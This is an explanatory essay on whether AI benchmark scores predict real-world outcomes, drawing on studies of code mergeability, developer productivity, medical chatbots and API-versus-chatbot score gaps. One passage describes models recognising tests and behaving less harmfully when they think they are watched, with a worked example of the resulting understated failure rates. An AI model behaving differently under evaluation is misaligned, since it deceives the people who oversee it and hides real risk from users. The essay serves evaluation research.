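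The third step is to compare the benchmark with a simple baseline. Larger and newer models do better at almost everything, so almost any benchmark will predict almost any outcome to some extent. The partial correlation shows what remains after allowing for a baseline z, such as general ability:

r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose a benchmark correlates with an outcome at 0.70, and both correlate with general ability at 0.80. After controlling for general ability, the correlation between the benchmark and the outcome is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.17. General ability alone explains 64% of the variation in the outcome, and adding the benchmark raises this to 65%.

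Gevers and Daelemans ran such a comparison in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) for commonsense benchmarks, which test everyday knowledge that people seldom state. They tested 23 open models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should need the same knowledge. They predicted each family's results on the eight tasks from those of the other five families. The baseline used model size and scores on three tests of other subjects, such as grammar and graduate-level science.

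Adding the commonsense scores consistently improved the predictions for only a few tasks, most clearly for one about characters' false beliefs and one about the physical plausibility of short stories. For three others, the gain depended on the choice of metric, and two social tasks, one of them on sarcasm, remained hard to predict. Corrected versions of the four benchmarks predicted no better than the originals, so removing faulty questions does not necessarily make a score more useful. Some of the eight tasks had very few questions (one had 31), which would weaken any correlation. All eight were also tests, so the results do not establish whether the scores predict performance at work, which a buyer would want to know.

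### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software problems, counts a problem as solved if a system's change to the code passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the change. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes.)

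The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so their judgement was noisy. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get 50%.

Even on this adjusted scale, the acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7). Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would have been rejected. Some had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem.

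The benchmark could also mislead a buyer who only wanted to rank the models. On the 95 problems in the study, GPT-5 passed the tests 61 times and Claude Opus 4 passed 60 times, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they may reject a different but equally good solution. METR looked for this in 27 problems and found it in one.

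METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. All five models are more than a year old. Their benchmark scores rose faster than their acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this difference was weak, and the difference largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. The 24-point gap is therefore a poor estimate for current systems, although a buyer still can't assume that code that passes tests is acceptable.

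### Developers who use AI tools

Another possible outcome is how much time a tool saves. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best systems at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own.

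The trial shows that a system can solve about half the problems in a benchmark of real software tasks and still slow down the people who use it. It did not compare systems with different scores, so it can't show whether higher-scoring systems save more time.

The result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI.

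If developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up most, the trial will underestimate the average time saved. Suppose that AI cuts the time needed by 10% on 60 tasks and by 60% on another 40 of the same length, an average saving of 30%. If developers hold back half of the 40, the average saving in the trial will be 22.5%.

The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and predicted that the findings would soon be outdated.

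METR has also surveyed people about how much AI increases their speed and the value of their work. Surveys are cheap and don't require anyone to give up AI, but METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. An evaluator who checks a benchmark against productivity may therefore be comparing one imperfect proxy with another.

### Medical advice for the public

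In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered trial that tested whether chatbots that do well on medical exams help ordinary people. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems, drawn from a set of ten written with doctors' help. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website.

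| How often someone or something named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high. The groups did about equally well in choosing what to do. The transcripts help explain the losses at each step. The participant's first message left out necessary information in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and participants were not good at picking the correct ones.

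The team then checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted these results. One used 236 exam questions about the conditions in the study. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants' success rates were below 20%. Across models and scenarios, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did.

The other test replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Their choices of what to do were only weakly related to people's choices.

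The gap between exam scores and people's results is too large to be due to chance, but the lack of correlation between them is weaker evidence. Some conditions had very few exam questions (tinnitus had only six), and a score based on six questions can have a standard error of 20 points. Because the trial included only three models, it also can't show whether exam scores would rank a larger group of chatbots correctly.

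The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether this will help real users. A model that asked better questions might prevent some of the losses in the table, but testing this would require another trial with people.

### Does a system behave in use as it does in a test?

Anyone who uses a score to predict behaviour assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the test. This assumption can fail even if the questions stay the same. Evaluators usually test a model through an API, which lets a program send prompts directly to the model, while most people use a chatbot on a website or in an app. The company may add hidden instructions, safety filters and other settings to the chatbot.

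In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chatbot interface. They used nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU and BBQ, and ran each question five times. To keep the comparison fair, they turned off personalisation, opened a new browser session for each run, and sent each prompt to both interfaces within seconds.

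On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chatbot, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API. A buyer who chose the newer model because of its API score might therefore get roughly the older model's performance in the chatbot. The ranking of systems could also change.

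The researchers tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API by adding published versions of the hidden instructions and changing the available settings. This sometimes changed the results but did not reliably remove the gap. They couldn't be certain that each chatbot used the same version of the model as its API, because companies don't usually disclose this. This makes the cause of the gap harder to find, but the gap affects chatbot users whatever its cause.

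The assumption can also fail if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. By 2026, developers had described signs of such detection in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises AI oversight for relying on benchmarks that do not capture how models "perform for the test".

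Suppose that a model does something harmful in 1% of situations that it takes for tests and in 10% of those that it takes for real work. If it recognises 80% of an evaluator's scenarios as tests, the evaluator will see a failure rate of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If it mistakes only 5% of real work for a test, the failure rate in use will be

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%

This is more than three times the rate in the evaluation.

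If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, recognition doesn't distort the measurement. An evaluator can check this by comparing the model's behaviour in scenarios where its written reasoning mentions a test with its behaviour in scenarios where it doesn't. But the two groups of scenarios may differ in other ways, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Building scenarios from records of real work makes them harder to recognise as tests. Checking a sample of real use avoids the problem, but only for harms common enough to appear in the sample.

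### Two views of what makes a benchmark useful

Some researchers consider a benchmark useful if it ranks systems correctly or predicts an outcome, even if nobody can say exactly what it measures. Others argue that a score supports conclusions beyond the test only if there is a theory of what produces it, because without one nobody can tell when the predictions will fail.

Image recognition provides some of the best evidence for the first view. *Compass and certificate*, by the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, describes a new test set for ImageNet that researchers built in 2019. Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Another group built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images chosen to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was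 the same.

In an essay about his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt reports the ImageNot result and argues that rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than accuracy figures do. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Researchers got these results without agreeing on a theory of visual understanding.

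Some researchers now design benchmarks to predict results outside the test. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to produce new benchmarks that better predict which of two models is preferred, using data on such preferences. The new benchmarks also predicted preferences among larger models that were not used to build them.

However, Hardt does not think that a good record of prediction is enough. The essay accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks, says their success is known only in hindsight, and calls for research into why they worked. The introduction to a Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), summarized Hardt's view as being that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

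Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, defend the second view. They argue that a score by itself measures, at best, how well a model does on a particular dataset and learning problem, and that any substantial claim about a broader task, such as image classification in general, requires further assumptions. Raji and colleagues criticise "general" benchmarks but do not deny that they are useful.

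Koyejo thinks the two sides are mostly talking about different uses of a score. A developer can use a benchmark to see whether a change has made a model better, while a regulator needs evidence that a system is good enough to release. A developer who relies on a misleading score may waste a training run, but a regulator who does so may put other people at risk. In interviews that Koyejo cites, practitioners in every setting used benchmarks to compare models, but those who worked on products and policy often found them inadequate for important decisions.

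The statistics used by each side can also lead to different conclusions about the same scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to represent paid work. A factor analysis gave no reason to treat these four as measuring a separate ability. But when Zhu predicted each of them from the other eleven benchmarks, three factors did better than a single general one, reducing squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the variance of the scores is 1. This improvement was small, and it reversed with another family of prediction methods. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, so the improvement was not specific to paid work.

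Zhu's study is also a good example of keeping to a threshold. One hypothesis was that controlling for release date would lower the main factor's share of the variation by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported that the hypothesis had failed.

### When conditions change

The shift from image classifiers to language models tests both views. In the ImageNet era, researchers trained competing models on the same images. Language model developers instead train on huge collections of web text, and outsiders seldom know how much of that text resembles a given test. Hardt compares this to an exam for which a weaker student may have crammed more.

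In the equation X = λη + m + e, cramming adds to the systematic error, m. Suppose model Y scores 80, with 70 points from ability and 10 from preparation for this kind of test. Model Z scores 77, with 75 points from ability and 2 from preparation. Y ranks first, although Z would do better on a job for which neither had prepared. When all models had the same training data, m was probably similar for all of them and had little effect on the ranking.

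Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. If this raised both models' preparation to 10 points, Y would score 80 and Z would score 85, which would rank them correctly. The remedy rests on a small theory that scores depend on preparation as well as ability, but the theory does not define the ability. A researcher who knew only that benchmark rankings had been reliable for ten years would have had no reason to expect them to become unreliable or to try this remedy.

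A supporter of the first view could reply that it is enough to keep checking the predictions. A software firm can record each week how many AI-written changes its maintainers accept. If the benchmark stops predicting that number, the firm will find out within a month or two and can switch to another without needing a theory. This is a good answer when results arrive quickly and mistakes are easy to reverse.

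Many language-model benchmarks combine results from several tasks, and Hardt notes that adding weak models to such a benchmark can also change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's rank on three tasks, so the lowest total wins. Y comes first on the first two tasks and second on the third, for a total of 4. Z comes second on the first two and first on the third, for a total of 5. Two weak models then join, finishing last on the first two tasks but between Z and Y on the third. Y drops to fourth on that task and its total rises to 6, so Z takes the lead with 5. Evaluators who want to use only the order of the models still have to decide how to combine the tasks, a choice that depends on what they want the order to represent.

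### When outcomes are rare or nobody sees them

Checking predictions against results is much harder for the most serious safety risks. If none of 20 models has ever helped to cause an epidemic, the outcome is zero for all of them. Because the outcome does not vary, its correlation with any benchmark is undefined, and we cannot tell whether the benchmark predicts it well or badly.

Even a harm that does happen may be too rare to appear in a test. Suppose one model causes serious harm in one conversation per million and another in ten per million. In a test of 10,000 conversations, the first has a 99% chance of causing no harm and the second has a 90% chance, so the test will probably not tell them apart. Over a billion conversations in use, the first would be expected to cause serious harm in 1,000 and the second in 10,000. Developers might then learn the difference if victims reported the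 harm, but only after it was done. Koyejo makes the related point that regulators, unlike companies, can't simply try out a system before making a decision.

Evaluators therefore measure something more common that they believe leads to the harm, and this belief is a theory even if they don't write it down. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives an example from biology. Some evaluations test whether a model can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. Finding these errors is not direct evidence that the model could help a person work out why a real experiment had failed. The answer format also matters, since many people who can't name the capital of Laos will pick it from a list of four cities.

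But a plausible theory can also be wrong. In the Oxford trial, a chatbot with excellent medical knowledge did not help people identify their conditions, although it was reasonable to expect that it would. The theory was still useful because it could be divided into steps: the person describes the problem, the model suggests the right condition, and the person accepts the suggestion. The researchers could then see how often each step failed, which neither the exam scores nor the final results would have shown.

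Evaluators can do the same for part of the path to a biological attack. They can test whether a model gives correct advice about a failed experiment, whether beginners understand and follow the advice, and whether beginners with the model complete a harmless laboratory procedure more often than beginners without it. NIST's November draft on how much AI helps people do new things is about experiments of this general kind. The overall risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and whether anyone would stop them. No test of the model measures either, so a claim about the overall risk needs other evidence for both.
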